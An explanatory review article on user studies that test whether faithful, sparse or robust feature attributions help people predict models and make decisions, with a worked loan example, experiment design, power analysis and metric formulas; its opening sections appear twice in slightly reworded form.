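# Do faithful, sparse or robust feature attributions improve human decisions? Evidence from online user studies

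## Feature attributions and the experiments that test them

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, or a shade on a heatmap, for its influence on that output. Attributions come from explainable AI, the research field that tries to make complex models understandable to people. Rong, Leemann and colleagues surveyed 97 of the field's user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) and found that attributions were the type of explanation examined most often.

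Researchers usually judge feature attributions by computing a score for a property such as faithfulness (how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does), sparsity (how few features it marks as mattering) or robustness (how little it changes when the input changes slightly), without having anyone use the attributions. Many assume that a better score means a more useful explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), however, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, considered computed scores most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of explanation that scores well. Such experiments now exist, and most run online with lay participants and a simplified task.

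### One loan decision

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications and recommends a loan at 60 points or more. The score is a weighted sum of four features, so anyone can work out the attribution by hand. The average application scores 62. One applicant scores 49, so the model recommends rejection.

| Feature | Weight in the model | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
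| Debt | −1 per £1,000 | £10,000 | £24,000 | −14 |
| Missed payments | −6 each | 1 | 2 | −6 |
| Income | +0.5 per £1,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 | +5 |
| Credit history | +2 per year | 8 years | 9 years | +2 |

Each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the average. The four contributions add up to −13, the drop from 62 to 49. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives this rule for linear models whose features are independent of one another. The contributions describe the model, not the applicant. The −14 for debt means that the bank's formula lowers the score by 14 for debt that is £14,000 above the average, whether or not such debt makes anyone less likely to repay.

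In most real models, features interact. Debt may count for more when income is low, so its contribution depends on whether income is considered before or after it. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee) averages each feature's effect over all possible orders, and the resulting contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model that gives the closest copies the most weight. This produces a short list of weighted features. Image heatmaps such as those of *Grad-CAM* (2016) overlay colour on the regions of a picture that counted towards a particular label.

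*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compares two ways of displaying the same attribution. One shows signed attributions, and the other keeps only the scores that favour the model's prediction. In the loan case, the simpler display would show debt and missed payments and drop the two features that raised the applicant's score. The two remaining bars add up to −20, so a person who relied on them would put the score at 42 instead of 49. Shortening an explanation often makes it less faithful in this way, which is one reason it matters whether sparsity or faithfulness helps people more.

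### Four tasks, four meanings of a better decision

In *forward simulation* a person predicts the model's output for a given input. The right answer is whatever the model predicted, even if the model was wrong. If the attribution is visible, anyone who knows the average score of 62 can add up the bars, get 49 and answer "reject" without understanding anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore had participants study explained cases and then predict the output for new cases without explanations. They also balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that participants could not score well by guessing the true label. Other researchers leave the attribution on the screen during the test and hide only the output, which tests how well a person can read a display as well as what they have learned about the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues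 measured both abilities.

In *counterfactual simulation*, a person predicts how the output would change if an input changed. Our applicant might ask whether paying off half the debt would be enough. It would just be enough, because £12,000 less debt adds 12 points and brings the score to 61. Nobody can read this off the bar of −14, which shows the total effect of debt relative to the average, not the effect of each thousand pounds. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed asking people what they would have to change to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal preferred to show an edited input and ask people to predict the model's output, which is easier to score.

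In a *forbidden-feature task*, a person judges whether the model used a feature it should not use. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank employee who must check whether a model used gender or race to make a recommendation. The correct answer is yes if the feature affected the output even slightly. An explanation that leaves out minor features to save space could therefore hide the one the employee is looking for.

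A *joint decision* is a decision about the world that a person makes after seeing the AI's recommendation. For example, a loan officer sees "reject", sometimes with an attribution beside it, and decides whether to lend. The right answer depends on whether the applicant would repay, so researchers use cases with known outcomes. Rong and colleagues describe the hope that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This requires the person to follow correct recommendations and overrule wrong ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance.

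So the meaning of "better decisions" in this literature depends on the task. Suppose that the applicant with 49 points would have repaid. A participant in forward simulation who answers "reject" is right, because the model rejected the application, but a loan officer who also rejects it has made a mistake through overreliance on the model. An explanation that makes the model's reasoning look compelling could therefore improve accuracy in forward simulation and reduce it in loan decisions. A gain on one task is at most indirect evidence about another, even when the participants, the model and the attributions are the same.

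### The course of an online experiment

Researchers begin by advertising the study on a platform where people do short tasks for pay. Studies in this field often use Mechanical Turk, Amazon's general marketplace for small online jobs, or Prolific, which recruits specifically for research. For example, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) admitted Prolific members in the UK or the US who had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier work, and paid them £3 for an estimated 20 minutes.

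The choice of platform affects data quality. Amazon Mechanical Turk screens workers mainly by how often clients have rejected their work, according to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, and academics are expected to pay everyone who finishes, so a careless worker can avoid rejections. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found participants on Prolific more likely than those on Mechanical Turk to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Prolific participants passed an average of 2.79 of three attention checks and Mechanical Turk participants 2.28. Excluding participants who fail helps, but according to *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*,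 this alone does not guarantee good data from the rest.

Careless participants add noise and also shrink the measured difference between groups. If a third of each group clicks at random, a gap of 15 percentage points among the attentive participants becomes 10 in the group averages. A study with poor recruitment can therefore miss a real effect.

After giving consent, participants read instructions about the task and the display. Nofshin and colleagues explained what a negative number on a feature meant, but did not tell people how to turn the numbers into a decision. Participants then take a comprehension check, with questions such as which measurement has the largest effect. Of the 287 participants whom Nofshin and colleagues recruited, 156 passed. The results therefore apply to people who can read the display, and may be better than they would be among everyone who might see such an explanation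 at work. Baer and colleagues screened people before assigning them to groups, which keeps the groups comparable. Screening after assignment could remove more people from a group shown confusing explanations, and the groups would then differ in more than the explanations they saw.

Training trials come next. In the study by Baer and colleagues, each participant predicted the AI's answer in 20 cases and learned its actual answer after each prediction. This feedback lets a person work out how the explanation relates to the output. The 20 test trials that followed looked the same but gave no feedback, and the main result is the share of correct predictions in them. Someone who guesses on 20 two-way questions will get 12 or more right about one time in four, so a single participant's score of 60% means little.

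Most experiments end with a survey in which participants rate how satisfying or clear they found the explanations, and often describe in their own words the rule they think the AI follows. Researchers keep these answers separate from the test score because a person can feel well informed and still predict badly.

Many of these studies use invented settings. Nofshin and colleagues had participants treat extraterrestrial patients, much as *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) had done. Participants know nothing about alien medicine, so a correct answer has to come from the explanation and the training. Baer and colleagues used artificial curves with unlabelled axes for the same reason. These tasks differ from real work, where a loan officer, for example, knows a good deal about debt and can notice when an explanation makes no sense.

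### Who sees what, and compared with whom

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version of the explanation, and researchers compare the groups that saw different versions. In a within-subjects design, every participant sees all the versions. Rong and colleagues found that slightly more than 55% of the studies they surveyed used a between-subjects design, around 30% used a within-subjects design, and about 15% used a mixture.

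Comparing participants with themselves removes the differences between quick and slow learners, so a study can use fewer participants, which helps when they are scarce, as doctors are. The drawback is carry-over, because a person who has learned how a model works from good explanations still knows it when shown bad ones. Bin Rawshan and colleagues dealt with this by giving each group only one type of explanation and testing everyone both with and without it. Hase and Bansal measured each participant's accuracy before and after showing the explanations. Some of the improvement in this design may come from extra practice, but the comparison between explanation methods is still fair if all groups practised equally.

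Testing whether an explanation helped also requires a control. The simplest is a group that sees no explanation. This shows whether the display as a whole makes a difference, but not why, because any chart may slow people down or make them look harder at the inputs. A placebo explanation addresses this problem by looking like an explanation but carrying no information about the model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed random importance numbers in the same style of bar chart as the real ones. Another method is to shuffle real explanations so that each appears with a case it was not written for, which has the advantage of keeping them entirely normal in appearance. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) does this with written explanations.

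However, a placebo can mislead people, so if they do better with real attributions than with random ones, the real ones may have helped or the random ones may have done harm. Researchers can distinguish these effects only if the study also has a group without explanations, as *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) does.

The remaining control is a rival explanation, as when one group sees SHAP and another sees LIME. This comparison shows which to choose, but the better one may help no more than giving no explanation. Baer and colleagues had neither a placebo group nor a group without explanations. They compared different levels of one property with each other and used the 50% expected from guessing as a reference point.

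### Setting a property, or comparing ready-made methods

Suppose that participants who see SHAP predict a model's behavior better than participants who see LIME, and that SHAP also has the higher faithfulness score. Faithfulness could explain the result, but so could other differences between the two displays, which may also differ in how many features they show, how stable they are from case to case and how they look. Nofshin and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work for this reason: such studies don't show why one method did better, so a new task requires a new study. Correlating the scores of several methods with human performance does not solve the problem, because the other differences vary along with the scores. Randomly assigning participants supports the claim that SHAP caused the better performance, but it doesn't identify which property of SHAP was responsible.

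Researchers can instead set the property directly. Baer and colleagues generated curves and planted the deciding feature in them, so they knew what a perfect explanation would highlight. They then shifted the highlighted region sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place, keeping the colours, smoothness and general appearance the same. Participants were randomly assigned to one of these levels, so any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the displacement. This supports a causal claim about faithfulness, at least in the sense of pointing to the right place.

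Nofshin and colleagues followed the same logic with a different technique. They searched for explanations that satisfied one property, such as sparsity, while being as faithful as that constraint allowed. The properties compete, however. A robust explanation of a jagged function has to ignore the function's sharp changes, which makes it less faithful. When people do better with the robust explanation than with the faithful one, the study therefore measures the combined effect of more robustness and less faithfulness, not the effect of robustness alone. I think this is the right comparison for a designer who faces the same tradeoff.

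## Feature attributions and the experiments that test them

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, or a shade on a heatmap, for its influence on that output. Attributions come from explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models understandable to people. They are the type of explanation the field's user studies examine most often, according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 such studies by Rong, Leemann and colleagues.

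Researchers usually judge feature attributions by computing a score, without asking anyone to use them. The score may measure faithfulness (how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does), sparsity (how few features it marks as mattering) or robustness (how little it changes when the input changes slightly). Many assume that a better score means a more useful explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) considered computed scores most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of explanation that scores highly. Researchers have since run such experiments, most of them online with lay participants and a simplified task.

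### One loan decision

Suppose a bank's model scores every loan application and recommends a loan at 60 points or more. The average application scores 62. One applicant scores 49, and the model recommends rejection. The model is a weighted sum of four features, so readers can work out the attribution by hand.

| Feature | Weight in the model | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
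| Debt | −1 per £1,000 | £10,000 | £24,000 | −14 |
| Missed payments | −6 each | 1 | 2 | −6 |
| Income | +0.5 per £1,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 | +5 |
| Credit history | +2 per year | 8 years | 9 years | +2 |

Each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the average. The four contributions add up to −13, which takes the score from 62 to 49. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives this rule for linear models with independent features. The contributions describe the model rather than the applicant. The −14 for debt is the effect on the bank's score of owing £14,000 more than average, whether or not such debt makes anyone less likely to repay.

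Real models are rarely so simple. Debt may matter more when income is low, for example, and then its contribution depends on whether income is considered before or after it. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders, and the resulting contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The result is a short list of weighted features. Image heatmap methods such as *Grad-CAM* (2016) overlay colour on the regions of a picture that counted towards a particular label.

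The same attribution can be displayed in different forms. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compares signed attributions with a simpler display that keeps only the scores in favour of the model's prediction. Shortening an explanation in this way often makes it somewhat less faithful. In the loan case, the simpler display would show debt and missed payments and drop the two features that counted in the applicant's favour. Its two bars add up to −20, so a person who relied on them would put the score at 42 instead of 49.

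### Four tasks, four meanings of a better decision

In *forward simulation* a person predicts the model's output for a given input. The right answer is whatever the model did, even when the model was wrong. If the attribution is visible, anyone who knows the average score of 62 can add up the bars, get 49 and answer "reject" without understanding anything about the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) therefore had participants study explained cases and then predict the output for new cases without explanations. It also balanced cases the model got right against cases it got wrong, so that participants could not score well by guessing the true answer. Other researchers leave the attribution on the screen during the test and hide only the output, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran both kinds of test. A test without explanations measures what a person has learned about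 the model, while a test with them also measures how well the person reads the display.

In *counterfactual simulation*, a person predicts how the output would change if an input changed. The applicant might ask whether paying off half the debt would be enough. It would be just enough, because owing £12,000 less adds 12 points and brings the score to 61. Nobody could work this out from the bar of −14 alone, because the bar shows the total effect of debt relative to the average, not the effect of each thousand pounds. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people what would have to change in the input to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal instead showed people an edited input and asked them to predict the model's output, which is easier to do at scale.

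In a *forbidden-feature task*, a person judges whether the model used a feature it should not use. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employee who must check whether a loan recommendation depended on gender or race. The answer is yes if either feature affected the output at all. An explanation that leaves out minor features to save space could hide the one the employee is looking for.

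A *joint decision* is a decision about the world that a person makes after seeing the AI's recommendation. The loan officer sees "reject", perhaps with an attribution beside it, and decides whether to lend. The right answer depends on whether the applicant would repay, so researchers use cases for which they know the outcome. Rong and colleagues describe the hope that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. That requires the person to follow good recommendations and overrule bad ones. Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts a wrong recommendation.

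"Better decisions" has no single meaning in this literature. Suppose the applicant with 49 points would have repaid the loan. A participant in forward simulation who answers "reject" is right, because the model rejected the application. A loan officer who follows the model's recommendation and rejects the same application makes a mistake through overreliance. An explanation that makes the model's reasoning both clear and persuasive could therefore improve people's predictions of the model but worsen their lending decisions. A gain on one task is at most indirect evidence about another, even when the participants, model and attributions are the same.

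### The course of an online experiment

Researchers first advertise the study on a platform where people do short tasks for pay. Studies in this field often use Mechanical Turk, Amazon's general marketplace for small online jobs, or Prolific, which recruits for research. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, admitted Prolific members in the UK or the US who had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of 98% or more, and paid them £3 for an estimated 20 minutes.

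The choice of platform affects data quality. According to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, Amazon screens Mechanical Turk workers mainly by how often clients have rejected their earlier work, and academics normally pay everyone who finishes, so a careless worker can keep a clean record. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that Prolific participants were more likely than those on Mechanical Turk to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Prolific participants passed 2.79 of three attention checks on average, compared with 2.28 for Mechanical Turk participants. Excluding participants who fail attention checks has improved data in the past, but it does not guarantee good data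 from the rest, according to *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*.

Careless participants add noise and shrink the measured difference between groups. If a third of each group clicks at random, a gap of 15 percentage points among the attentive participants shrinks to 10 in the group averages. A study with poor recruitment can therefore miss a real effect.

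After giving consent, participants read instructions about the task and the display. Nofshin and colleagues explained what a negative number on a feature meant, but did not tell people how to turn the numbers into a decision. Participants then take a comprehension check, with questions such as which measurement has the largest effect. These checks can exclude many people. Of the 287 participants Nofshin and colleagues recruited, 156 passed. The results then apply to people who can read the display, and may look better than they would among everyone who might encounter such an explanation at work. Baer and colleagues screened people before assigning them to groups, which keeps the groups comparable. If screening came after assignment and a confusing explanation caused more people to fail in one group than another, the remaining groups would differ in more than what they saw.

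Training trials come next. In the study of Baer and colleagues, each participant predicted the AI's answer in 20 cases and, after each prediction, learned what the AI had answered. This feedback lets participants work out how the explanation relates to the output. They then completed 20 test trials in the same format but without feedback, and the main result is the share of these they answered correctly. Someone who guesses on 20 two-way questions will get 12 or more right about one time in four, so a single participant's score of 60% is little evidence that they did better than guessing.

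Most experiments end with a survey in which participants rate how satisfying or clear they found the explanations. Some studies also ask them to describe in their own words the rule they think the AI follows. Researchers keep these answers separate from the test score because a person can feel well informed and still predict badly.

Several of these studies use invented tasks so that participants cannot rely on prior knowledge. Nofshin and colleagues had participants treat extraterrestrial patients, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) had already used an alien setting, and Baer and colleagues used artificial curves with unlabelled axes. A correct answer therefore has to come from the explanation and the training, or from luck. However, these tasks differ from real work, in which a loan officer knows a good deal about debt and can notice when an explanation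 makes no sense.

### Who sees what, and compared with whom

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version of the explanation, and the researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every version. Of the studies Rong and colleagues surveyed, slightly more than 55% used a between-subjects design, around 30% used a within-subjects design, and about 15% used a mixture.

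Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between quick and slow learners, so a study can use fewer participants, which helps when they are scarce, as doctors are. The drawback is carry-over, because people who have learned how a model works from good explanations still know this when they see bad ones. Bin Rawshan and colleagues dealt with this by giving each group only one type of explanation and testing everyone who received explanations both with and without them. Hase and Bansal measured each participant's accuracy before and after showing them explanations. Some of the improvement in this design may come from extra practice, but the comparison between explanation methods is still fair if all groups practiced equally.

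Testing whether an explanation helped also requires a comparison. The simplest control is a group that sees no explanation. This shows whether the display makes a difference but not why, because any chart may slow people down or make them look harder at the inputs. A placebo explanation addresses this by looking like an explanation while carrying no information about the model. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) showed random importance numbers in the same style of bar chart as the real ones. Another way to make a placebo is to shuffle real explanations so that each appears with the wrong case, as *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) does with written explanations. Shuffled explanations have the advantage of looking normal.

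However, if people do better with real attributions than with random placebo ones, the real ones may have helped or the random ones may have done harm. Telling these apart requires another group without explanations, which *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) includes.

The remaining control is a rival explanation, as when one group sees SHAP and another sees LIME. This comparison shows which method to choose, but the better one may still be no more useful than no explanation. Baer and colleagues compared different levels of one property with each other and used the 50% expected from guessing as a reference point. They had neither a placebo group nor a group without explanations.

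### Setting a property, or comparing ready-made methods

Suppose that participants who see SHAP predict a model's outputs better than participants who see LIME, and that SHAP also has the higher faithfulness score. The difference in performance could be due to faithfulness, but it could also be due to how many features the two displays show, how stable they are from case to case or how they look. Nofshin and colleagues argue that much of the earlier work has this problem, and that because it does not show why one method did better, a new task requires a new study. Randomly assigning participants supports the claim that SHAP caused the better performance, but does not show which of its properties was responsible.

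Researchers can instead set faithfulness directly. Baer and colleagues generated curves in which they had planted the deciding feature, so they knew what a perfect explanation would highlight. They then shifted the highlighted region sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place, keeping the colours, smoothness and general appearance the same. They assigned participants to these levels at random, so they could attribute a reliable difference between the groups to the displacement. This supports a causal claim about faithfulness, at least in the sense of pointing to the right place, for artificial explanations of a simulated AI. The experiment does not show how far the claim applies to the output of SHAP or LIME.

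Nofshin and colleagues followed the same logic with a different technique. They searched for explanations that satisfied one property, such as sparsity, while being as faithful as that constraint allowed. The properties compete, so the comparison is not entirely clean. A robust explanation of a jagged function has to ignore the jags, which makes it less faithful. If people do better with the robust version than with the faithful one, the study cannot separate the effect of added robustness from the effect of lost faithfulness. It is still the right comparison for a designer who faces the same trade-off.

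### How many participants an answer takes

People differ in skill and luck, so two groups will rarely have the same average score even if the explanations make no difference. To judge the gap between the averages, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The result is called the effect size. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points, so a gap of 8.6 points would have an effect size of about 0.5.

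Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention researchers aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of announcing an effect where there is none. For two groups of *n* people each, and a one-sided test (one that looks for a difference only in the predicted direction), the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power is approximately

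(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The square root reflects how much the gap between two averages varies by chance. The result is 2.487 × 0.447, or about 1.1 standard deviations, with 10 people per group, and 2.487 × 0.2, or about 0.5, with 50. With the spread that Baer and colleagues assumed, the true gap would have to be 19 percentage points in the small study, which is nearly four questions in a test of 20, and fewer than two questions in the larger one.

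Baer and colleagues aimed for 50 people per group. Nofshin and colleagues had a median of 10 and also corrected for multiple comparisons, so an effect had to be even larger to reach significance. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) had 20 people per explanation setting, enough to detect an effect of about 0.8.

If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, a study with 10 people per group will detect it only about three times in ten. A null result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that a property does not matter. An observed gap must also reach about 0.74 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true effect by nearly half or more. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found that 88.1% of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis.

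Researchers sometimes want to show that a difference is negligible, for example that a slightly less faithful explanation serves people about as well. An ordinary test cannot show this, since it may fail to find a loss only because the study was small. In a non-inferiority test, researchers state in advance the largest loss they would tolerate (the margin), assume that the true loss is at least that large, and check whether the data rule this out. Baer and colleagues set the margin at 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20 questions.

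If participants did 3 points worse on average with a less faithful explanation, a study with 50 people per group and the same spread as before would rule out a loss of more than about 8.7 points. That is within the 10-point margin, so the explanation would pass. A study with 10 per group would rule out only losses above 15.7 points, which wouldn't settle whether the loss is within the margin. A very large study could show both that a loss is real and that it is smaller than the margin. Whether a 10-point loss is tolerable is a judgement that depends on how the explanation is used, and a bank checking for discrimination might want a much smaller margin.

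### Views of the evidence

Researchers draw different conclusions from these experiments. Some hold that faithfulness matters most, because an explanation that misdescribes the model will mislead whoever relies on it. Others put brevity first, arguing that people can take in only a few features at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues had already asked for both in 2016. Nofshin and colleagues argue that the useful property depends on the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) represents the view that property scores do not predict how much an explanation will benefit people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, are an early source for the view that attributions seldom improve joint human-AI decisions.

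## How faithfulness, sparsity and robustness are defined and measured

Faithfulness, sparsity and robustness each have many formulas, and an explanation can score well on one formula and badly on another for the same property. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected the formulas in the literature and found that the same property may be called robustness in one paper and stability or even fidelity in another. Nofshin and colleagues report over 100 formulas, including more than 23 for robustness.

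A model *f* takes an input *x*, a list of feature values, and gives an output *f*(*x*). The attribution *w* is a list of weights, one for each feature. A reader multiplies each weight by the feature's value and adds up the results, so *w* corresponds to the weight column of the loan table, not the contributions column. The symbol *x*′ denotes an input close to *x*.

### Sparsity

The simplest measure of sparsity, and the one Nofshin and colleagues use, is a count:

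sparsity loss = number of non-zero weights in *w*

In words, count the features whose weight is not zero. A lower count means a sparser explanation.

Suppose a model scores applicants as 0.6 × income + 0.3 × savings + 0.05 × postcode, and one applicant has a scaled value of 1 for all three. The model's output is 0.95. An explanation with all three weights has a count of 3 and reproduces this output exactly. Keeping only the two largest weights lowers the count to 2 and the weighted sum to 0.90, so the error is 0.05 and the squared error is 0.0025.

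The explanation no longer shows postcode, which can stand in for race, so an employee checking for forbidden features would wrongly clear the model. The omission barely increases the squared error because postcode has only a small effect on the prediction.

The count has a practical weakness too. Many attribution methods give every feature at least a tiny weight, so the count simply equals the number of features. A common alternative is the L1/L2 ratio:

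L1/L2 = (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

The ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 1 when one feature has all the weight and √*n* when all *n* features have equal weight, so for the three-feature model it can range from 1 to 1.73. Dropping postcode lowers the ratio only from 1.41 to 1.34 because postcode had little weight, but it reduces the number of features with nonzero weight by a third.

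Subhash and colleagues describe two other measures. The first converts the weights into shares of the total and computes their entropy, which is zero when one feature has all the weight and highest when the shares are equal. Entropy is easy to compute but may not match what people find complex. The second, effective complexity, is the smallest number of top features that keeps the model's expected error within a chosen tolerance. Computing it requires running the model. The count, the ratio and the entropy depend only on the explanation, so an explanation can be perfectly sparse by these measures even if it describes the wrong model.

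### Faithfulness as reproducing the output

Nofshin and colleagues measure faithfulness by how well the weights reproduce the model's output near the input:

faithfulness loss = average of (*f*(*x*′) − *w*·*x*′)² over inputs *x*′ near *x*

The loss is the average squared difference between the model's output and the weighted sum of the feature values, calculated over many inputs near the original one. For a model that answers yes or no, the loss is the share of nearby inputs for which the weighted sum leads to a different answer from the model's.

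Error has to be averaged over nearby inputs because a wrong explanation can have zero error on a single input. In the postcode example, raising the weight of income from 0.6 to 0.65 would make the two-feature explanation add up to exactly 0.95. Its error for this applicant would be zero, even though it would overstate income and omit postcode. The error would show up only for applicants with other values.

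Explanation infidelity, a closely related measure, compares the change in output that the attribution predicts for a given change in the input with the actual change in the model's output. The attribution doesn't have to reproduce the output's overall level, and the measure suits attributions that describe differences from a reference point.

### Deletion, insertion and overlap

Deletion and insertion scores test whether the features an explanation selects affect the model's output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two basic versions, where *R* is the set of selected features and *s* is the model's support for the output it gave.

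comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* deleted)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

Comprehensiveness is the support lost when the selected features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the support lost when all other features are removed, so lower is better. Other scores repeat the test for many sizes of *R*. A deletion curve tracks the support as features are removed, starting with the highest ranked, and the support should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order, so a faithful ranking should make the support rise quickly.

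The earlier applicant scored 49 when the threshold was 60. If support for rejection is the number of points below the threshold, it is 11 for this applicant. Deleting a feature means setting it to the average applicant's value. The simplified display includes debt and missed payments. Deleting both raises the score to 69, which is 9 points above the threshold, so support becomes −9 and comprehensiveness is 11 − (−9) = 20. Keeping only those two gives a score of 42 and support of 18, so sufficiency is 11 − 18 = −7.

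An explanation that keeps all four features has a sufficiency of 0. Lower is better, so the display that omits everything in the applicant's favour is rated as more faithful. Subhash and colleagues use the absolute difference instead, which gives the simplified display a score of 7 and the complete one 0, reversing the order. Both formulas are called sufficiency and trace back to the same original paper.

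Deleting a feature also requires choosing what replaces it. When the reference is the average applicant, debt has the largest effect on the loan score (−14). When the reference is zero, income has the largest effect (+25), followed by debt (−24), credit history (+18) and missed payments (−12). Zero income is also unusual, and a complex model may react to the unusual input as well as to the missing information. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried several replacements for words and image patches and chose those that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any further drop in performance probably comes from inputs that don't resemble the training data.

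Researchers who have planted the right answer, as Baer and colleagues did, can measure overlap:

overlap = size of (highlighted region ∩ true region) / size of highlighted region

This is the share of the highlighted region that lies in the right place. Another common version divides the overlap by the total area the two regions cover. If the regions are equally large and overlap by 70%, the second version gives 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Overlap measures faithfulness only if the model uses the true region. For example, a person may draw a box around the dog in a photograph to mark the true region, but the model may have recognised the photograph by its grass.

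### Robustness, and a function with a ripple

Nofshin and colleagues define robustness through its opposite:

robustness loss = largest value of ‖*w* − *w*′‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖ over inputs *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*

Here *w*′ is the attribution for *x*′, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The score is the largest ratio of the change in the attribution to the change in the input, over all inputs within radius *r*. A score of zero means the attribution is perfectly robust.

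The function *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.1 sin(20*x*) is a straight line with a slope of 1 plus a small ripple. If the attribution is the local slope, it equals 1 + 2 cos(20*x*), which is 3 at *x* = 0 and −1 at *x* = 0.157. The attribution changes by 4 while the input changes by 0.157, a ratio of about 25. A person who compares these two nearly identical inputs would learn that the feature strongly raises the output in one case and lowers it in the other.

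Starting from *x* = 0, the ratio peaks at about 29 when *x*′ is 0.117, slightly higher than the ratio of 25, and this is the robustness loss for any radius of at least 0.117. With a radius of 0.01 the loss is only about 4, so the score depends on the chosen radius.

An attribution that gives the slope as 1 everywhere has a robustness loss of zero but misses the ripple. Whether that makes it unfaithful depends on the neighbourhood. The table gives the faithfulness loss of both slopes around *x* = 0, with all points in the neighbourhood weighted equally.

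| Neighbourhood | Loss with slope 3 | Loss with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.0027 |
| −0.125 to 0.125 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.35 | 0.0049 |

The local slope is far more faithful in the narrow neighbourhood. The two tie when the neighbourhood extends about 0.125 to either side, and beyond that the constant slope is more faithful. Over the widest range, its error is more than 200 times smaller than the local slope's. So the constant slope, which is the robust one, is also more faithful for large changes. Someone at *x* = 0.157 who used the local slope of −1 to estimate the output at *x* = 0.471 would expect it to fall by 0.314, but it rises by 0.314.

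The right neighbourhood depends on which changes the reader has in mind, not on any property of the model. LIME involves the same choice, since someone must decide how quickly the weight of the altered copies falls with their distance from the original.

One of the models in Nofshin and colleagues' study has this shape, with a much stronger ripple. Each feature contributes a straight trend plus 5 sin(20*x*). For the feature whose trend has a slope of 20, the local slope ranges from −80 to 120.

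Another robustness formula, which Subhash and colleagues call max-sensitivity, takes the largest change in the attribution without dividing by the change in the input. For the same ripple, it gives 4 at any radius of 0.157 or more. An attribution can jump abruptly and still count as robust by this measure if the jump is small enough. Measures based on the largest change can depend on a few isolated points, so some researchers average over the neighbourhood instead. Methods also produce weights on different scales. Dividing every weight by ten makes an attribution ten times more robust by the ratio above without changing the order of the features. Some formulas use percentage changes to prevent this.

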